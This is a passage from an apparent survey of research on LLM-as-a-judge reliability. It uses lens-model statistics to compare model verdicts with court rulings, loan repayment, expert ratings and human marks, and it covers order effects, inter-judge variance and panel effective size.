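cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The cosine is 1 if the two sets are proportional and −1 if the model reverses every weight. Matching (G) also depends on how the cues overlap. For linear predictions from two standardized cues with a correlation of ρ:

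G = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ρ(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂) √(b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂))

The two formulas give the same result when ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.90, and the institution uses only the first cue while the model uses only the second, the cosine is 0 but G is 0.90. The cosine can also overstate agreement. At the same ρ, if the institution's weights are 1 and −0.8 and the model's are 0.8 and −1, the cosine is 0.98 but G is 0.62.

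The statistic closest to consistency in Weller and Barkett's work is the AUC of a regression that predicts the model's verdicts on cases left out of the fit. Unlike R_s, AUC doesn't depend on how often the judge approves. If the regression's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for approvals and refusals, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 for a judge that approves half of the cases, but only 0.43 for one that approves 5.5 per cent.

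### The right to a fair trial

Weller and Barkett's first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues covering topics such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. A regression on these cues predicted the court's decisions with an AUC of 0.714, so the cues capture only part of the court's reasoning.

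Ten language models then decided the same cases from structured profiles. The cosine similarity between each model's regression weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano were near or below zero. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark results predicted its rank.

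Models whose weights were closer to the court's also agreed with its decisions more often. The correlation between cosine and accuracy was 0.85 across 30 combinations of ten models and three sets of instructions. The lens model equation predicts a relationship like this. R_e is the same for every model, so achievement rises in proportion to G if R_s varies little and C is small.

### Loans in southern Germany

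The second study used 1,000 credit files, with 20 cues such as loan duration, savings and housing. Each file is labelled "good" or "bad" according to whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, gives this definition and explains that everyone in the files had already received a loan, between 1973 and 1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, defines the labels in the same way. The study therefore compared the models with repayment outcomes, although Weller and Barkett describe the labels as a bank's decisions. What the study calls the bank's weights are the weights that predict repayment.

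The table shows the results for 600 of the files, half of them good loans. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and approval rate.

| Model | Cosine with target weights | AUC of verdicts from cues | Rated good | Accuracy | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.93 | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.04 |
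| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.94 | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 0.94 | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.12 |

This looks like high consistency with poor matching. The cues predicted the models' verdicts much better than they predicted repayment, for which the AUC was 0.776. Under the same assumptions as before, GPT-5.4-nano had an R_s of about 0.75 and the task had an R_e of about 0.47. If C is 0, the model's achievement of −0.12 implies a G of about −0.33. Perfect consistency would lower its achievement to about −0.16, and perfect matching would raise it to 0.35. The AUCs for the verdicts were high partly because the models saw only the profile, so they couldn't use any information that the regression lacked.

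DeepSeek-v3.2 had some knowledge of which loans were good, although its accuracy, like that of the other four models, was near 50 per cent. It rated only 33 of the 600 loans good, and the published percentages imply that 24 of those 33 were. Its threshold was very strict, but that may have been sensible. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version that Weller and Barkett cite, specifies that accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. At those costs, rejecting everyone would cost 300 units, DeepSeek's errors cost 321 and GPT-5.4-mini's cost 1,146, although the two models' accuracies differ by only four percentage points.

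Faulty labels may explain some of the poor matching. According to the 2019 page, the coding of the 1994 version contains "severe errors". One of them reverses the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers appear to be German. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that this makes no difference to a numerical model, which uses only the codes, not their meanings. But a language model reads the descriptions, so if the profiles used the 1994 code table, the models were judging false descriptions of the borrowers, and even an expert on credit would have done badly.

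The correlation between cosine and accuracy was also weaker in this study, at 0.77 with all the models and 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Weller and Barkett suggest this is because the court follows stable, public doctrine, while credit decisions mix sound judgments of risk with social attitudes that have since changed. This explanation is much weaker if the labels record repayment. A simpler possible explanation is that the cosines covered a narrow range (−0.25 to 0.21), so differences in matching could produce only small differences in accuracy.

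### Telling a model which weights to use

Weller and Barkett also ran both studies with instructions that described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, based on the target weights. These instructions resemble the task information that helped human judges. On the court cases, the weights of eight of the ten models moved closer to the court's. GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose from −0.21 to 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to 0.63 and Minimax M2.7's from 0.59 to 0.77. The other gains were too small to be statistically significant, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had little room to improve.

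A different set of instructions told each model how its weights differed from the target and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved about as much as before, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50. On the credit files, Grok was told that it had been rating too few borrowers good, and it then rated 99.5 per cent of them good.

Describing the target weights to the models barely improved their credit verdicts. All five models moved toward the target weights, but no cosine exceeded 0.21 and accuracy stayed near chance. The models did rely more on important cues. For example, the share of weight on the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. However, these shares measure only the size of a weight, not its direction, so some models may have relied more on a cue while using it in the wrong direction.

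Reliance on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, and its average share dropped from 0.11 to 0.05, although the target was 0.13. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resisted a discriminatory weight, but they can't rule out that the models generally have difficulty adopting someone else's policy. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because the shares add up to a fixed total, so each one shrinks when other weights grow.

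Weller and Barkett don't count this failure to match as a fault, since a closer match to prejudiced decisions could mean copying the prejudice. Using repayment as the criterion removes the loan officers' prejudice from the correct answers, but not from the sample, which contains only people the bank accepted. A protected characteristic may also predict repayment even where the law forbids lenders to use it. Researchers can't estimate a weight on sex from these files, because single men have the same code as women who were married, separated or divorced.

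Asking a model how much weight it gives each factor is a poor substitute for estimating those weights from its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of the credit cases, but the regression showed that the model made little use of it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judges' stated reasons in an experiment that added author labels to answers. On LitBench, a set of creative writing, swapping the labels "human" and "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 14 percentage points. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels.

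### How closely a judge follows its own rubric

Developers often give an LLM judge a list of criteria and ask it for a score on each one before it reaches an overall verdict. A regression of the verdict on those scores shows how closely the judge follows the list. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports this regression for four older judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

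| Judge | Variance explained by a weighted sum | Added by squares and products | Unexplained | Implied R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 3% | 26% | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 4% | 45% | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 2% | 52% | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 3% | 60–61% | 0.61–0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 3% | 71% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 3% | 87–90% | 0.26–0.32 |

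The last column is the square root of the first column of figures. It has the same form as R_s, but its cues are the judge's own scores instead of measured features of the answers, so it can't show whether the judge scored correctness or style accurately.

Some of the unexplained part may be steady, as with any low R_s, although the title calls it noise. If DeepSeek's verdicts on the same pairs correlated at 0.60 from one run to the next, 40 of its 90 unexplained points would be random and the other 50 would be steady. The steady part could come from an unlisted preference, such as one for long answers, or from the rubric's instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that followed this instruction would weigh conciseness differently in a proof and a poem, so a single set of weights would fit its verdicts badly. Another possible cause is that the researchers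 recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict.

Adding squares and products of the scores made little difference, so simple interactions between the criteria aren't the explanation. Most pairs of the five scores also had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges may have based all five on one general impression of the answer.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of the competing models, the rubric scores explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. They regard this as an illusion of stability. Averaging over hundreds of questions is a reasonable way to rank models if the verdicts depart from the rubric at random, but it does not help someone who acts on a single verdict, as an automated overseer does.

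### Eighty-seven attributes

A longer list of criteria can show whether judges have steady preferences that a short rubric misses. Using 50,013 pairs of answers, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 LLM judges which answer was better overall and, in separate questions, which had more of each of 87 attributes. A logistic regression on a judge's own attribute judgments predicted its overall choices with about 82 per cent accuracy on average.

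Each judge's weights were reproducible, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when Cao and colleagues estimated them separately from two halves of the data. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Differences in weighting help explain why judges disagree, since two judges who chose different winners still gave the same answer on 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that matter most, including factual accuracy, where it was 64 per cent.

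Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, which came from people, other AI systems or benchmarks. On new pairs, agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Without one dataset whose labels could be guessed from style, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points. In the lens model's terms, the refitted models are outcome models that use the judge's own attribute judgments as cues, so their gain isn't a pure measure of missing knowledge.

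These data also show that agreement with the labels can rise without a rise in cosine similarity. For Qwen3.5-4B, a formula with only six attributes raised agreement with the labels from 63.8 to 68.6 per cent, but its weights had a cosine of 0.57 with those of the full 87-attribute formula, slightly below the unadjusted judge's 0.59.

### Length, style and citations

Other researchers regress preferences on measured features of the answers. The findings on length, the most familiar feature, seem to conflict. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers to research questions. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that six LLM judges, including GPT-4.1, favoured shorter ones.

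The regressions measure different things. Maia Polo and colleagues model a judge's score as a multiple of the underlying human preference plus a weighted sum of features. A negative weight on length means that when people like two answers equally, the judge scores the longer one lower. A judge with a negative weight can therefore still prefer long answers, but less than people do. Developers who penalize length to correct an LLM judge may move it further from human preferences, although people may be wrong to prefer longer answers.

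On questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, all six judges also gave less weight to creativity and more weight to bold text than people did. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences on technical questions, but that part of the sample was small. They warn that their estimates show associations, not causes.

Citations had a clearer effect. After the researchers controlled for length and content, four LLM judges chose answers with more diverse citations 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more often. People had the same preference, but it was weaker. The LLM judges couldn't look up the sources, so they were rewarding answers for appearing well supported.

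How well a judge's preferences match people's also depends on the subject. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that LLM judges and people agreed on about 70 per cent of pairs in a combined set of preference data but only about 30 per cent in a set of legal advice. If every verdict is a choice between two answers, guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so the lower figure suggests that the judges tended to prefer the legal advice people rejected. The agreement rate doesn't measure whether the judges or the people were right about the law.

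### Expert ratings and pupils' progress

Human preferences and expert ratings often stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared the same AI verdicts with both expert ratings and a measure of pupils' progress. Sixteen language models read transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons and rated aspects of the teaching, such as behaviour management and how well the teacher dealt with pupils' misunderstandings. Trained experts had rated the same lessons from video. The measure of progress was each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much pupils progressed over the year compared with what their earlier results predicted.

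Hardy and Kim measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of lessons that two sources rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. The models that agreed most with the experts did no better at predicting pupils' progress, and in many cases their ratings had a more negative relationship with it. Someone who checked the models only against expert ratings could have concluded that they knew something about good teaching, even though their ratings were often negatively related to pupils' progress.

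Predicting a year's progress from a few minutes of one lesson is hard for anyone. In preliminary tests on four aspects of teaching, the experts' ratings correlated only weakly with value-added scores (tau between 0.02 and 0.12). A weak signal could explain why the models' correlations were near zero, but it doesn't easily explain why so many were negative. On misunderstandings, the median correlation for individual models was about −0.15, after a correction for measurement error in the value-added scores that moved it further from zero.

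Combining the models' ratings made the results worse. When Hardy and Kim weighted each model's rating by its results on a test of teaching knowledge, the median for misunderstandings fell to −0.28. Unanimous ratings of behaviour management were also more negative than individual ones, although the two sets cover different cases because the models were unanimous on only some lessons. Averaging keeps the errors that the models share, so if their shared weights have the wrong sign, a panel of models is wrong more consistently than its individual members.

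Hardy and Kim attribute half of the variation in error to causes that all the models share, and suspect their common training data. The choice of model accounted for only 4.8 per cent and the choice of prompt for 1.0 per cent, not counting interactions. But every model was measured against the same value-added scores, so any part of pupils' progress that can't be predicted from a transcript counts as a shared error, regardless of the models' training data. The agreement among the models' ratings is better evidence of a common bias, because it doesn't depend on how predictable the pupils' progress was.

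## Studies that repeat the same judgment

The regressions in the previous section mostly used one verdict per case, so they couldn't show how much of a judge's unexplained variation was random. Getting a second verdict on the same case makes it possible to measure this. Repeating judgments works better with language models than with people, because a person who marks an essay twice may remember the first mark, while a model starts afresh each time.

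### What each kind of repeat can isolate

| What changes between readings | What the analyst can isolate | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Randomness in the model's text generation | Any error the judge makes every time |
| Order, wording, scale or spelling | The judge's sensitivity to that one feature | Errors that don't depend on the feature |
| The judge, with every judge scoring every case | Differences in leniency, and disagreements about particular cases | Errors that all the judges share |

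Repeating an unchanged prompt measures the reliability of the verdicts, which limits how high consistency (R_s) can be. Swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change which one the judge prefers, so if it does, the judge was wrong at least once. When several judges score the same cases, an analyst can separate a judge's general leniency, which doesn't affect its correlation with the criterion, from its disagreements with the other judges about particular cases, which can affect that correlation. These designs are easier to run because they don't require a criterion, but without one they can't show which verdicts are right.

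### Averaging removes variance and leaves bias

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied language models that judge their own work. A model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and then scored them in random groups of four over several rounds. Each solution's final score was its average over the rounds.

Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Let p be the probability that the incorrect one ends up with a score at least as high as the correct one. Then p is the expected error on that pair, and it has two parts:

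p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. If the judge always gets the pair wrong, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. If it gets the pair wrong one time in ten, they are 0.01 and 0.09. For a coin flip both are 0.25, so "bias" here includes half the error of a judge with no preference. Over all pairs, the share of error due to bias is the chance that a fresh run would also get a pair wrong if one complete run got it wrong.

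They estimated the variance and squared bias from 20 complete runs, using Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on contest mathematics, programming and puzzles. The variance was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Between 10 and 20 rounds it dropped by 19 to 28 per cent, while the squared bias changed by at most 8 per cent. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87 per cent of the error. By extrapolation, it would make up 91 to 99 per cent with unlimited rounds.

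Averaging also reduced the bias in the early rounds, because a few more rounds usually put a pair in the right order when the correct solution has the higher long-run average but the scores fluctuate. The remaining bias comes from pairs in which the incorrect solution has the higher long-run average, since more rounds make the wrong order more likely.

The remaining bias limits the judge's usefulness. The accuracy of the chosen solution levelled off, on average, 14.3 percentage points below the chance that at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below the chance that at least one attempt was correct.

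A judge can give the same wrong verdict almost every time it reads a solution. One contest problem asked for the smallest product of three positive numbers, and the answer was 1/576. An incorrect solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and got 576. When GPT-OSS-20B scored this solution alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 readings. When it scored the same solution in groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20. In one group that included a correct solution, the judge compared the two answers and identified the faulty assumption. Showing the judge other solutions usually corrected the error, while more readings of the solution alone would have done almost nothing.

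### Same order, reversed order

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open-weight judges on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with a reference verdict for each pair. The judges used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, same order (100 pairs) | Verdicts changed, reversed order (100 pairs) | Verdicts changed, reversed order (534 pairs) |
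|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 47 | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 19 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 43 | 40.3% |

A developer who ran the test twice would have found these judges perfectly repeatable. Greedy decoding almost guarantees that result, so it is weak evidence about the judge. Reversing the answers showed that between a fifth and a half of the verdicts depended on the order of the answers, which is irrelevant to their quality.

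Judges were less accurate on pairs where their verdict changed with the order of the answers. In the original order, they agreed with the reference on 47 to 51 per cent of these unstable pairs, compared with 60 to 69 per cent of the stable ones. If a judge picks a different answer in each order, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the reference, so its average accuracy on those pairs must be 50 per cent. Running both orders therefore identifies pairs on which the judge is no more accurate than chance, but it requires twice as many judgments. Shaik and colleagues trained a probe on the judge's internal states that could predict some of these cases from a single reading, with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.85.

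More accurate judges are less sensitive to the order in which they see the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead, and reversed the order of the answers. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and the share of its verdicts that changed was −0.957. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 per cent of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7 per cent.

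In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models compare answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the models judged every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from one model, so they were close in quality. Twenty graduate students also judged answers to a sample of 50 questions.

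| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy version | Inconsistent pairs, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The best model of 2025 looks more consistent than the students, but the comparison favours the models. Feng and colleagues had different students judge each pair in its two orders, so that the students couldn't rely on memory. The students' figure therefore partly reflects disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

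The same study tested a way to make a judge more consistent in the lens model's sense. The judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the rate of inconsistent pairs by 16.1 per cent, which suggests that the judge had been changing its criteria from pair to pair, much as Tom's attention varied from proof to proof.

Among the 13 models, those with more inconsistent pairs also tended to make more errors against reference verdicts (rank correlation 0.89). Consistency under reversal is therefore some evidence of accuracy when the judges differ widely in ability, but making a particular judge more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it correspondingly more accurate.

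### Format, spelling and rating scales

A judge's verdicts can also conflict when their format changes, perhaps because of the formatting stage that Feldhus and colleagues traced. Feng and colleagues compared the ranking implied by each model's separate scores with its direct choices between pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, the two agreed on 77.7 per cent of easy pairs and 41.5 per cent of hard ones. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent model when the order was reversed, they agreed on 68.5 and 32.5 per cent. A judge's stability in one format is a poor guide to whether it would give the same answer in another.

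Spelling shouldn't affect a verdict about content either. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 short texts. The judges had to decide whether each text supported a stereotype-related claim about one named person, about another, or about neither. The researchers then added typing errors, used informal spellings or removed punctuation at a realistic rate. Gemma-4-12B changed between 0.7 and 1.8 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the type of noise, and Llama-3.1-8B changed between 4.3 and 12.3 per cent.

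When judges changed their verdicts, they moved from "neither" to naming a person far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. Errors like these don't cancel out over many texts, so a survey of messy social media posts would overestimate bias. Ryu and colleagues measured changes from each judge's verdict on the clean text, but didn't check whether that verdict was correct.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, examined whether the steps of a rating scale work as intended. They had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness and fitted a Rasch model, which describes each rating as follows:

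log odds of choosing a category over the one below = comment − question − rater − step

The four terms are the comment's hatefulness, how hateful a comment must be for raters to endorse that question, the rater's own threshold, and the difficulty of that step on the scale. On a working scale, each step is harder than the last, so "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree". The steps were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models' ratings for violence nevertheless agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.758. Human raters had trouble with the same three questions, and the published human scale reduces each to two categories.

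### The spread between judges

One judge's repeated verdicts on the same output usually vary much less than verdicts from different judges. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for language models in German public administration. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times each. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3) also scored 200 outputs for each measure.

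When GPT-4o mini scored the same output repeatedly, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. Across the three judges, the average standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as large. The variance (the standard deviation squared) between judges was about 5 times the variance within one judge for faithfulness to the source, and about 17 times for sensitivity to irrelevant material. GPT-4o mini's scores varied even with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, because the provider doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

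Leniency explains only part of the disagreement. If the judges had differed only in leniency, they would have ranked the outputs in nearly the same order, but the average rank correlation between them was only 0.43 to 0.68. Dalerci and colleagues read the cases with the largest disagreements and found that the judges followed different rules. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated a causal link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Dalerci and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which human annotators agreed about as poorly on similar tasks, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks.

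Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out what differences between judges do to a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers n questions, m times each, and K judges from a pool of T score every answer. The variance of the model's average score is:

σ_q²/n + σ_a²/(nm) + σ_r²/(nmK) + (σ_j²/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Three of the four variances measure differences between questions (σ_q²), between repeated answers to one question (σ_a²), and between the judges' average scores (σ_j²). The fourth (σ_r²) is a residual that includes disagreements about particular answers.

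In their data for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, these are 0.634, 0.076, 0.564 and 0.339. With 80 questions, one answer each and one judge from a pool of five, the first three together contribute 0.016 to the variance and the last contributes 0.339, so the choice of judge accounts for about 95 per cent of the total. Using 800 questions would cut the contribution of the first three to 0.0016 but leave the last unchanged, because only adding judges can reduce it.

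A judge's leniency depends on whose answers it is scoring, so the choice of judge can affect how models rank. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, a tie for first place, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same model 5.99 and put it last.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and the total number of judgments stays the same. In simulations with five judgments per question, using a single judge put a different model first than the full panel did in 51 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent under rotation. The simulations compare each result with the panel's average, so a preference that all five judges share would count as correct.

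### Stable marks and accurate marks

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges each mark the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Human marks were available for comparison. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

| Source of variation in the marks | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2% |
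| Differences in the judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Disagreements between judges about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeat readings by the same judge | 7.8% |

On average, the most lenient judge marked the essays 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe marked them 189 points below. However, the judges' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although their average marks were about 150 points apart.

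Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking guide, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). For a set of English essays, the order changed considerably (0.56). Model updates also affected severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, a change that a school tracking its pupils over time could mistake for a sharp decline in their writing.

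Most judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one reading, and the others needed two. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, caused between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between readings. Developers can therefore control much of a judge's repeatability by changing the temperature.

Accuracy was harder to achieve. Two trained people had marked each of the English essays, and the typical difference between their marks served as a human standard. The best judge's typical error was larger than that difference on three of the four essay sets (0.85 points against 0.63 on one, and 3.54 against 1.88 on another) and slightly smaller on the fourth (2.63 against 2.74). The two people's average marks differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges was 15 to 33 per cent. The best judges came closer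 to human performance in ranking the essays. Their correlations with one trained marker were between 0.51 and 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other marker.

Severity is easy to correct with some human marks. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average offset and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mainly from disagreements about particular essays. Measured against the human marks, with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a severe judge, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays. After the correction it wrongly failed 10 per cent, but it then wrongly passed 16 per cent.

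### What repeats can say about matching

Sunkavalli's figures allow an estimate of how much random inconsistency lowered these judges' correlation with the human marks. That correlation was about 0.515 on average, using the mean of three readings. For a judge whose readings varied by the average amount, unlimited readings would raise it only to about 0.52. Random inconsistency therefore explains almost none of the gap between the judges and the human marks.

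Poor matching (G) might explain the gap, but the study can't confirm it. The judges might weigh the features of an essay wrongly, or they might depart from their own weights in a steady but uninformative way. The human marks could also be unreliable, because they came from websites that correct practice essays and Sunkavalli had only one set for each essay. To separate these explanations, an analyst would have to measure features of the essays and regress both the judges' marks and the human marks on them. Similarly, the bias that Buvanesh and colleagues measured shows that a judge repeatedly prefers the wrong solution, but not whether the judge gives a feature the wrong weight or misses it altogether.

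Statistics calculated from a single reading, without the correct answers, are even less informative. Zhu (not the lead author of *CyclicJudge*) examined three such statistics from test theory, using Claude Haiku 4.5's marks on short science answers. One of them, the dependability index, looks like the probability of a correct pass or fail decision. At a pass mark of five out of ten, Haiku's decisions were correct for 92.8 per cent of the answers, but the index was 0.600 for Haiku's marks and only 0.543 for error-free marks. Another, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, was also lower for the error-free marks (0.781) than for Haiku's (0.812).

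These statistics treat the ten items on the checklist as a sample from a longer list and count any variation due to which items were chosen as error. This makes sense for an exam board that wants to know whether a candidate would pass a different version of the exam, but it doesn't tell a developer whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

Repeated mistakes can make a judge look more reliable. Haiku's errors clustered in particular answers and questions. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same overall rates, KR-20 fell from 0.522 to an average of 0.470. Zhu recommends also calculating such statistics on the correct marks, to see what a perfect judge would score. Sunkavalli's 0.80, like any reliability figure, depends partly on how much the essays differ in quality. The standard deviation between readings, about 43 points out of 1,000, isn't affected by those differences.

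### When a panel helps

Unlike repeated readings by one judge, a panel of different judges can cancel steady errors as well as random ones, as long as the judges make different errors. If each judge in a panel of n has the same error variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.20, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than five.

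Judges' errors are correlated enough that a panel provides much less evidence than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.21. This limit held even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

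Someone who ignores these correlations will be overconfident. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a comparison on samples of 100 answer pairs was statistically significant 79 per cent of the time when every vote was treated as a separate observation, and 52 per cent of the time when each pair was counted once.

Juries made of repeated readings by one model are the weakest. Yang and colleagues formed such juries by sampling the same judge several times. On LLMBar, errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 among Qwen3 jurors and at 0.664 to 0.706 among MiniMax jurors. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one reading and 48.2 per cent with a majority of five, a difference of about eight cases out of 419. If five readers were each right 46.3 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right only 43 per cent of the time, because a majority vote magnifies whichever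 tendency is stronger. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

Sunkavalli's essay data give a rough estimate of what a panel could add. If the judges are interchangeable and the panel averages their marks, the variance shares imply a correlation with the human marks of 0.56 for three judges and 0.58 for all twelve, compared with 0.515 for one judge and 0.52 for one judge with unlimited readings. Most of the gain comes from the first few judges, as it did with effective votes. Averaging does not remove errors the judges share, and if they share a weight with the wrong sign, a panel can do more harm than a single judge, as Hardy and Kim found with ratings of teaching.

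Replacing a weak judge with a better one can help more than adding readings from the weak one. When Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B score programming solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B, the proportion of misordered pairs fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and the accuracy of the chosen solution rose from 57.0 to 71.6 per cent. They also tried Gemma-4-E4B, which had almost the same squared bias as Qwen on these problems (0.17 against 0.18) but made different mistakes. On 6.2 per cent of the pairs only Qwen chose the correct order, and on another 7.7 per cent only Gemma did. These are the pairs on which a panel of the two could improve on either judge, but a simple vote would tie, so the panel would have to use the judges' scores to decide which had the stronger grounds.

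## Reward models and other judges trained on verdicts

A panel of judges has to read every new case. Developers avoid this by fitting a reward model to many raters' verdicts, much as Goldberg proposed modelling his clinicians' mean rating. Because they fit the model to verdicts rather than to an independent criterion, it is a flexible form of judgmental bootstrapping. It averages out much of the raters' random error but reproduces the mistakes they share.

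### Fitting scores to preferences

The data are prompts, each with two answers and a rater's choice between them. The rater may be a person or a language model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that some proportion of all possible raters would prefer the first answer and that each label is a random draw from that population.

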